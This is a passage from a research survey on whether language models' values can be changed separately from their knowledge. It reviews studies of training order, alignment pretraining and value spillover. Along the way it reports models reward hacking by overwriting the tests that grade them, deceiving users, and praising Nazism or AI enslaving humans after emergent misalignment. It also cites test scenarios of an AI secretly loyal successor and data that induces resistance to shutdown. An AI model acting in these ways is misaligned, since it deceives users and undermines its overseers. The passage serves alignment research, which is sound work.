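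| Model and measure | Before | After "Claude hacks" | After "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Largest model, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Reward hacking came up about equally often in both sets, so exposure to the topic doesn't explain the difference. Two smaller models didn't fit the pattern completely. Both sets were also very large, at 92 million and 150 million tokens, and each was repeated three times.

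The umbrella control doesn't explain the increase in hacking very well. If someone wants to give users honest reviews, learning that Claude writes dishonest ones gives them no reason to do the same. But the model produces Claude's words, so a fact about Claude is also a fact about the character the model is playing. If the model believes that this character wants something, it can start to act on that wish itself.

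Some documents in the second set claimed that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. After reading them, the largest model reasoned about reward more often but hacked less, as an agent would if it wanted reward and now believed that following the user's intent earns it.

Realistic post-training removed most of the harm. In Haiku, it removed the increase in attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code, and nearly all of the increase in deception. Some smaller effects on hacking and flattery remained after some kinds of post-training.

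### Old birds and true sentences

Training data can change a model's persona without mentioning the model. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a result from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), in which training on outdated bird names led a model to adopt a 19th-century persona. When asked about recent inventions, for instance, the model might name the telegraph.

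That answer is a change in apparent belief, and anyone who thought the year was 1850 would give it, whatever their values. The result bears on values only if the model also adopts the period's opinions about, say, who should vote, and keeps them when told today's date. Even the change in belief may be shallow. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of a historical figure hardly changed how the model represented claims from that figure's era. On a scale where a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1, false claims that the figure would have believed rose by only 0.05.

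Training for truth can also change a model's apparent opinions. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on several datasets of true and false statements. These models tended to score left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones. Reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences already leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further.

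The umbrella control applies here too, even though this looks like knowledge affecting values. Agreement with "The government should subsidise wind power" depends on what someone believes about the climate as well as on what they want, so better information could change the score without changing any value. The datasets may also have favoured a writing style more common on one political side. A cleaner test would be to state the relevant facts in the prompt and see whether the lean remained.

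### Asserting what it doesn't believe

It matters a good deal whether a model believes a new fact. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong trivia answer might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while an extremely wrong one might place it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers then asked the models open questions on unrelated topics and counted the misaligned answers, meaning those that showed harmful or hostile attitudes.

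The share of misaligned answers ranged from 4% after training on the mildest mathematical errors to more than 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, hardly fell, apart from a modest drop after some of the trivia training. The trained models wrote wrong answers to open questions but still gave the right answer a higher probability in multiple-choice tests.

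Very wrong answers differ from slightly wrong ones in more than believability, so Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also changed one fact at a time. They chose 12 facts that the model firmly believed and taught it a false version of each in two ways. For one dataset, they instructed the model to write answers that asserted the false version and never admitted it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the false version and everything that followed from it were true. They deleted the instructions before training, so the model learned only from the questions and answers.

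A truth probe measured how much the trained model still favoured the real fact:

surviving belief = (average score of true version − average score of false version) ÷ spread of scores on unrelated prompts

Among models trained under the instruction to assert, those that kept more of their belief in the true version were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 after the researchers excluded one fact, about Pluto, that didn't fit the pattern. The coherent story produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and most models trained on it came to represent the false version as true.

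The belief that changed most therefore did the least damage to the model's values. This supports separability, because it suggests that developers can update a fact without making the model malicious if the model really accepts the update. The damage came from training the model to assert something it still represented as false, so the result concerns honesty as much as beliefs about Pluto. However, the two datasets differed enough in wording that a simple word-counting classifier could tell them apart, so belief may not be the only cause. The researchers also haven't tried preference training or full retraining of the weights.

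### What preference training does to exam scores

Preference training rarely removes much measured knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the base model and the finished assistant the same multiple-choice exams, and the base model averaged 73.7% and the assistant 74.0%. The assistant was less well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy less closely. Even Gilg and colleagues' sadistic Qwen kept nearly all of its measured knowledge.

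These exams can miss subtler damage, since a model may have learned an answer and still not give it. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer and more empathetic, and found that the models became more sycophantic and made substantially more errors. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) cite this study in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* as an example of a good value with bad side effects. The result is close to what we would expect from Byrnes's account, since warm people often avoid contradicting their friends. But a model can agree with a user's mistake without believing it, so the extra errors don't show that the models lost any knowledge.

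### From insecure code to false history

Emergent misalignment is a much larger change in values. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to coding, praising Nazi ideology or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so. With GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

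The link between insecure code and bad values doesn't depend on post-training. Betley and colleagues found the same effect in a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and it occurred more often there than in the assistant version. The trained base model answered everything with code, so they had to embed their questions in a programming task, which made it harder to tell hostile answers from ordinary insecure code.

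Betley and colleagues also report a marked difference on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, but that alone is weak evidence that the models' knowledge changed. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) trained models on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and on the same amount of text from Reddit. TruthfulQA scores fell about equally in both cases, and so did alignment, so training on social media posts of any kind may have this effect. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues also warn that a loss of ability can look like misalignment on the usual tests.

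Other evidence suggests that misaligned models become less willing to tell the truth. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The training raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered the model's score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the trained model along an honesty direction taken from the original model raised the score to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the method. The model would be unlikely to recover like this if it had simply forgotten the facts.

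Yet some beliefs do seem to change. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compared models playing historical figures with models misaligned by bad medical advice. In the misaligned Llama 3.3 70B, false claims that denied atrocities or endorsed the people behind them rose by 0.28 on the scale from false to true, more than five times the shift from playing a historical figure. Claims on neutral subjects stayed near zero. When the researchers put false claims into the model's earlier answers and then questioned those claims, the model stood by 56% of them, compared with 35% of true ones.

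Bad medical advice is full of falsehoods, so training on it could have directly made the model's beliefs less accurate. But the same rise appeared when the researchers trained a Qwen model on insecure code, which makes no claims about history. This is the best evidence that changing values changes beliefs. The change affects beliefs that a person with hateful values would have a motive to hold, but not beliefs about neutral facts. A probe for truth may also respond to how plausible or acceptable a claim sounds, in which case the shift would partly reflect how the model evaluates claims rather than what it believes.

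The two studies disagree about whether emergent misalignment rotates directions inside the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* infers from the success of its steering that the honesty direction doesn't rotate. The role-playing study measured a considerable rotation of the truth direction, with a cosine of about 0.58 between the original and misaligned models, though truth and honesty need not share a direction. The inference from steering is too strong, because the original direction can still steer a model after a rotation, as the old refusal direction did in one of the models that Du and colleagues tested.

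### Sixty-six values and their neighbours

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues measured how far training on one value changes others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave, including "no preachy tone", "political reticence" and "honest creative feedback". They trained four base models on one value at a time, using either imitation of 5,000 answers that expressed the value or DPO on 4,000 preference pairs. Existing data could supply the pairs for only 49 values. They then tested the models on 11,188 scenarios they had written, in which two values would lead to different actions.

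Let a be how strongly the original model's actions follow some other value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a′ the same measure after training. The spillover is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose, and (a′ − a) / a if it fell

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so it counts as 0.25. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5.

Developers can target a value in training, but they can't yet change it without changing others. Training Qwen-3-8B on one value with DPO moved that value by 0.33 on average and each other value by an average of 0.18, up or down. The average spillover onto a single untrained value was therefore more than half the intended effect, and the worst case was −0.79.

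Scenarios that pit values against each other will automatically produce some spillover, because a model that favors tact more must favor the competing values less. This should be a small part of the total, because each value was compared with dozens of others and the trained value was only one of them. Some of the remaining spillover may come from preference training in general, regardless of which value is trained.

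The pattern of spillover was similar across models trained by the same method, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 between any two. Between DPO and imitation, the correlation was only 0.58 to 0.69, so the way developers teach a value affects what else changes. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted spillover (0.05), so a developer who relied on the wording would have little idea which values go together in the model. Similarity between the activations the model produced when following or violating the values was a better predictor (0.45), but still far below the ceiling of 0.89 for any measure of this kind.

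People aren't much better at guessing side effects from training data. Ye and colleagues used automated search to produce 6,575 datasets of ordinary-looking conversations that each induce one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Machine learning researchers who were shown 64 of the datasets predicted the behaviour correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Anthropic found that a dataset of business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

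### Shared storage or a guess about the speaker

One explanation for all this spillover is that different behaviours share internal features. If the same features drive many harmful behaviours, as Betley and colleagues suggest, then training that strengthens a feature for writing insecure code also strengthens the other behaviours that depend on it. The other explanation, based on the persona selection model, is that the language model infers who is speaking. It would then treat insecure code, old bird names and documents about Claude as clues to a character, and infer that character's other traits.

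The second explanation fits the cases where researchers kept a behaviour but changed the apparent reason for it. Training a model on insecure code does little harm when the user in the training data has asked for that code. Similarly, Anthropic researchers quoted in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) found that adding one line to the training prompt, saying that reward hacking was acceptable, stopped the hacking from spreading into wider misalignment. They think that the model had learned from pretraining text that cheating and bad character go together, and that the line broke this connection. If cheating and malice simply shared weights, permission to cheat shouldn't have helped so much.

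A model can also infer a character from its prompt, without any training. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a prompt containing harmless facts about Hitler's life, written as questions and answers. After about six of these facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time, and its alignment score on unrelated questions dropped from about 92 to 53. This shows that inferring a character is enough to shift a model's apparent values, but fine-tuning might still shift them in another way.

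*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) intervened on the characters more directly. It first trained a model to respond the same way under a particular prompt as it does by default, which brought the internal representations of the two personas closer together. The effects of later training under that prompt spread more widely.

Two findings are harder for the inference account to explain. First, emergent misalignment shifted the model's representation of truth much further than playing Darwin did, even when the researchers gave a character the same amount of training. If emergent misalignment only meant picking a nastier character, the shifts should have been about the same size. Second, when the original model processed Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' two kinds of false data, its activations leaned towards dishonesty and manipulation about equally for both, although one kind caused more misalignment.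 If models infer character from their training data, the activations should have leaned further towards dishonesty for one kind than for the other. However, the researchers measured only eight traits, so they may have missed the one that mattered.

Results on which layers are trained don't settle whether changing a model's beliefs changes its values, or the reverse. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that an unsafe persona spreads further when training changes only early layers than when it changes only later ones. Shared features in the early layers would produce this, but so would early layers that supply the evidence used in later layers to determine who is speaking.

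The explanations also overlap, because a model has to store its characters somewhere. The toxic-persona feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o is both shared storage and a character. An experiment with traits that have no natural connection could separate the explanations. Researchers could pretrain one small model on stories in which people who collect spoons also tend to lie, and another on stories in which the two are unrelated, then train both to collect spoons. The first model could start lying under either explanation, since traits that occur together in text might also come to share features. The researchers would then repeat the training with a reason in every prompt, such as a museum paying for the spoons. The lying should mostly disappear if the model is inferring a character, because collecting spoons is no longer evidence about the collector, but it should persist if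 the traits share storage.

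## Do models trained in a different order turn out differently?

Nearly every model discussed so far learned to predict text before it acquired its preferences. The mixture of overlap and separation inside these models might come from that order, or it might appear regardless. To find out, researchers have to introduce value-laden text at different points in training. Several groups published such experiments in 2026 and found that timing can change how a model behaves, but hardly any of them examined how it represents its values.

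### What else changes with the order

Suppose a developer has 99 billion tokens of ordinary text and 1 billion tokens about how a good assistant behaves. One model trains on the assistant text at the end, and another trains on it mixed in from the start. The models differ in more than order because developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, towards the end of pretraining. The first model therefore trains on the assistant text when each example moves its weights least, but that text is also the most recent when the model is tested.

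A fair comparison gives both models the same text, in the same amount, and the same post-training. It should also test them again after they have trained on something else. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), the total amount of music data was fixed. Models given more of it during pretraining were worse than the others at predicting music straight after post-training, but better after a further round of training on chemistry. The first test alone would have made early exposure look like a mistake.

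### Base models that have already met assistants

These comparisons also need a model that has learned only by predicting what people write, and such models are getting hard to find. Pythia, a family of research models, was trained on text collected before transcripts of AI assistants were common. According to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), the training text of OLMo 2, a newer open model, contains such transcripts. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' outputs. Some researchers add test-like material on purpose. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained their base models on 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to teach them the test format.

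This weakens some of the earlier evidence about base models. If a base model was trained on thousands of polite refusals by ChatGPT, its representation of refusal may partly come from ChatGPT's preference training.

It isn't clear how much this matters in practice. *Who Put the I in AI?* predicted that the Pythia and OLMo 2 base models would differ in how they report on themselves, but the difference didn't appear. OLMo 2's results stayed flat across four trillion tokens of training. However, the paper lists OLMo 2's training text as Dolma v1.7, while *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) lists it as OLMo-Mix, so it's unclear how many transcripts the model was trained on.

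### Preferences inside pretraining

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), by Korbak, Shi and colleagues, was an early attempt to move preferences into pretraining. In their most successful method, an automatic scorer rated each passage, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict both kinds of passage, and a user started with the "good" marker to get acceptable text. The models had only about 100 million weights, but they produced less toxic text than models that were pretrained on unmarked text and trained on preferences afterwards.

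The markers also provide a simple kind of separability under intervention. The model keeps what it has learned about toxic text, and a single token determines whether it writes any. But this works only for properties the scorer rated during training.

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues changed the training text itself. They rewrote harmful pages to keep the useful facts and explain the danger, and turned the worst pages into requests followed by refusals. They also scattered a warning token through harmful text, so that while the model writes, a search procedure can drop any continuation that seems likely to lead to that token.

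In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) later tested a model from this project. It resisted jailbreaks well but refused 33.2% of harmless requests. When they applied their own post-training to its base model, it refused only 17.3% of harmless requests, but jailbreaks succeeded more often. Some of the apparent benefit of safer pretraining therefore depended on the post-training that followed.

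### Reading about good and bad AI

Tice and colleagues studied the more specific worry that a model trained on text about AI systems deceiving people or seizing power might behave the same way once it is told that it is an AI. Web text contains many such stories and articles.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of better-quality text in a late stage of pretraining called midtraining. One model trained on all of this text. For another, the researchers used a list of keywords to remove most discussion of AI, which took out 9.3% of the web text and 7.9% of the midtraining text. Two more models trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either well or badly.

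The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor share the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same scenarios. It wrote the other 1,503 from a textbook, and the synthetic documents did not cover those scenarios.

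The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. All four models received the same post-training. The last two columns show results when the prompt told the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Pretraining text | Base: article questions | Base: textbook questions | Post-trained: article questions | Post-trained: textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
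| Most AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Bad AI added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Good AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and the benefit survived post-training. Adding bad examples made the base model slightly worse on the article questions, but after post-training that model did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may target bad behaviour more easily when the model has already learned a lot about it. If so, the documents added to the model's knowledge of values, and later training could use that knowledge to discourage the behaviour they described.

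With the good examples, average scores on seven tests of ability fell from 49% to 45%, with the largest falls on two reasoning tests. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 53% to 47% in the models given the documents only late in training, although Tice and colleagues describe general knowledge as largely unchanged. They had the resources for only one run of each kind, so chance may explain part of these drops.

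### Is it the order or the content?

In the online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one commenter asked whether the lasting effect came from the order of the data or from its content. He proposed taking an ordinary pretrained model, training it on the same number of documents about good AIs and then applying the same post-training. He gave a 50% chance that the effect would persist about as well.

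The published paper includes a similar test. Some models were trained on the documents throughout pretraining, some only during midtraining, and some only in an extra billion tokens at the end. The table shows misalignment on the article questions, this time without the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless.

| When the documents appeared | Synthetic tokens | Good AI: base | Good AI: post-trained | Bad AI: base | Bad AI: post-trained |
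|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Very end | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

The documents changed base models most when they came last. After post-training, good examples worked best in the model that had trained on them throughout, but that model had trained on eleven times as many synthetic tokens as either of the other two. Those two trained on equal amounts, and the one that trained on them later did better. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing either, because documents made up half of the text in the final stage and only about 1% of midtraining. Still, these results give little reason to think that the documents had to come early.

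The same commenter suspected that the effect depended on how closely the documents matched the test questions. Fictional stories about virtuous AI did work much less well, but the researchers think this may be because the stories contain fewer direct descriptions of how an AI should behave.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives more support to his suspicion. OpenAI trained a reasoning model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same documents, then on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The good-AI version still did best on the original questions and the bad-AI version worst. But in tests based on realistic conversations, the two mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three did not clearly differ. Perhaps training on documents about alignment of any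 kind made the topic more prominent for the model.

Another participant in the discussion argued that filtering could backfire, because a model that has never read about reward hacking may not understand what is wrong with it and may generalise worse if it starts to cheat. A third thought that good examples would mostly hide early signs of misalignment, since a capable agent with almost any goal would gain from more power, whatever it had read. The experiments can't test this last objection, because models of this size are far from being able to seize power. Tice and colleagues did find that good examples did not protect the models against emergent misalignment when they trained them on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

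### The same reflections, early or late

Minder and colleagues came closest to varying the order alone. They had a language model write short first-person comments on about 10% of their pretraining documents, judging the content by a written constitution. They put a special token for the assistant before each comment. The model they trained learned about the world from the documents and saw what the assistant values in the comments.

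One model with 3 billion weights was trained on these comments throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and another was trained on them only in the last stage. That stage repeated the documents with their comments added, but the second model learned only from the comments, so both models learned from exactly the same set of tokens. Both then had identical post-training.

On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the early model chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the late one. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the late model favoured learning and creativity, as did a model that had never seen the comments. But the late model resisted jailbreaks at least as well as the early one.

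This is good evidence that timing can affect a model's choices, but the order itself may not be what matters. The late comments came while the learning rate was falling, so the updates may have been too small to change the model's priorities. The gap on the dilemmas was only about 4 points in a smaller model trained on less text. The early model's advantage on the dilemmas also depended on post-training with answers in the same style as the comments. After post-training with ordinary answers, the values it had learned early didn't carry over to the assistant in the dilemmas.

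When Minder and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the activations, the models lost much of their resistance to jailbreaks. Their general abilities were unaffected, and the early models still made better choices in the dilemmas than the others. Refusal was therefore at least partly separable from both knowledge and other values. But removing the direction weakened refusals in every model, whether or not it was trained on the comments early, so this separability doesn't seem to depend on when the models learned the values.

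The early comments, which never dealt with the dilemmas, seem to matter most in situations unlike the training examples. This may explain why late documents did so well in *Alignment Pretraining*, where they described AI systems facing the same kinds of choice as the test questions.

### Effects inside the model

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal et al., 2026) looked at models' activations as well as their behaviour. The study introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and warning tokens from *Safety Pretraining* at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. Until then, each model was trained only on safe text.

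Probes separated safe from harmful text more cleanly when the interventions had started earlier. The difference was slight without the warning tokens and larger with them. In ordinary use, however, the safest base models were those whose interventions started after 20% or 60% of training. The early start was best only with the search procedure that uses the warning tokens. A clearer representation of harm didn't reliably produce safer behaviour, as we would expect if the probes were detecting the model's knowledge of values rather than its own preferences.

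Starting earlier also meant training on more of the altered text, so timing and amount changed together. That text also contained facts as well as values. The model that started on it at the beginning answered 12.7% of a set of trivia questions correctly, compared with 5.8% for the one that started after 60% of training. Moving documents to a different point in training therefore can't change only when a model learns values, because the documents also teach it about the world.

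In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by inventing a world. Their models assigned crews to trading ships, and midtraining documents described dispatchers who either followed a charter of rules or maximised profit. The researchers then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model midtrained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time.

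When 164 of the examples, or 2%, were replaced with ones that put profit first, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, even though it had been trained on 190 million tokens about the charter. It could still recite the rules, and in conversation it endorsed them about as often as before. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, models sometimes quoted the charter word for word in their reasoning but still picked the cheaper crew.

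That is a clear case of separability under intervention, but it's also a reason for caution about relying on what a model learned first. Preferences from midtraining guided the model only as long as later training didn't settle the question. The charter documents came after ordinary pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show whether values learned from the start would have better withstood later training.

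### Learning how a cube works before learning to solve it

Researchers can vary the training order more freely with small puzzles. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to solve a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube. Some networks learned only to predict the best moves. Others first learned to predict the colours of all 24 squares after a series of random moves, then learned to solve the cube. A third group learned both tasks together. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for solving the cube and 0 otherwise.

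Learning to track the colours, either first or jointly, made the state of the cube easier to read with a probe and the networks easier to steer. To test steering, the researchers replaced a network's representation of one cube with that of another, then checked whether it chose a good move for the new cube. Networks that had learned to track the colours chose a good move more often. After reinforcement learning, they also solved more cubes, especially hard ones, and those that had learned to track the colours first did best.

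After steering, the network acts as if it had been given a different cube and still chooses moves to solve it, which resembles changing a belief while leaving a goal intact. But every network had the same goal, so the study tests performance rather than values. It also doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the networks that learned the colours first were trained on random moves, while those that learned both tasks together saw only the best moves. Researchers could test values by giving some networks a different target pattern and checking whether the change damages their knowledge of how the cube turns.

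### Agents that start with reward

Some older agents were trained on reward from the start, with no separate stage for learning about the world. Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied agents of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In one game, a coin always lay at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Reaching the end is the kind of substitute goal that Wheaton expects from such agents. However, both goals fit the training levels equally well, and the charter experiment shows that a model with extensive pretraining can also settle on either of two motives when its examples fit both.

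Another of these agents was a mouse that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues found 11 channels (parts of a layer) in its network that tracked the cheese's position. They could partly control where the mouse went by editing these channels.

So an agent can have a partly editable goal without first learning about the world. But the cheese's position is a fact, so the edit may have changed where the mouse "believed" the cheese was rather than how much it wanted cheese. As in the umbrella example, behaviour alone can't show which of the two changed.

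### Building the separation in

Designers can also keep values and knowledge apart by construction, whatever the order of training. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues describe one way in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The agent scores an action a in a situation s as

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The vector ψ(s, a) holds the agent's predictions of how much of each feature will follow from the action, with later amounts usually counted for less. The vector w holds the reward for one unit of each feature. Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes, and the two features are parcels delivered and flower beds crushed.

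| Route | Predicted consequences ψ | Score with w = (1, 0) | Score with w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the park | (10, 6) | 10 | 4 |
| Along the road | (7, 1) | 7 | 6 |

At first the robot values only parcels and goes through the park. Changing one number in w makes it take the road without changing its predictions about parcels or flower beds. An engineer can read the robot's values directly from w.

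Even here the separation isn't complete. ψ predicts what will happen if the robot keeps acting in a particular way after its first move. If w changes, the robot may also act differently later, which can make those predictions wrong. The designers must also choose features that cover everything they might want the robot to value. That is feasible for parcels, but nobody has a list of features that would cover honesty or kindness.

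*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) makes a more ambitious proposal, a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part would produce theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. The system would try to explain people's statements instead of imitating them. Developers could use it to estimate the chance that another AI's planned action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

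A powerful predictor with no preferences would need extensive knowledge of values to recognise harm, but people would decide how much risk to accept. If it worked, this would be the sharpest separation of knowledge from preferences. It's still an open question whether training can produce such a predictor, and deciding what counts as harm already involves a value judgment.

### The experiment that is missing

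None of these studies trained otherwise identical models on the same data with knowledge first, preferences first, or the two mixed, then measured how separable the models' values were, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. Minder and colleagues matched the data but mainly measured behaviour. Sam and colleagues examined representations, but they let the amount of safety data vary.

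The reversed order is especially difficult to test with language models. A model can't learn to prefer honest answers before it can read, so preference training on a network with random weights would teach it very little. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) tests a partial version of this order by starting reinforcement learning from unfinished pretraining checkpoints, but its tasks are mathematical.

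A simple artificial world would avoid this problem. Researchers could train small networks to predict what happens in a maze and to prefer one kind of object over another, using the same examples in all three orders. All the networks would then need a short final stage with both kinds of example, so that none had an advantage from what it learned last. Researchers could compare the directions for "where the object is" and "how good it is", reverse the preference, and check whether the network still correctly predicts what happens in the maze. They would also need to move the object without changing the preference, to avoid the ambiguity in the cheese experiment.
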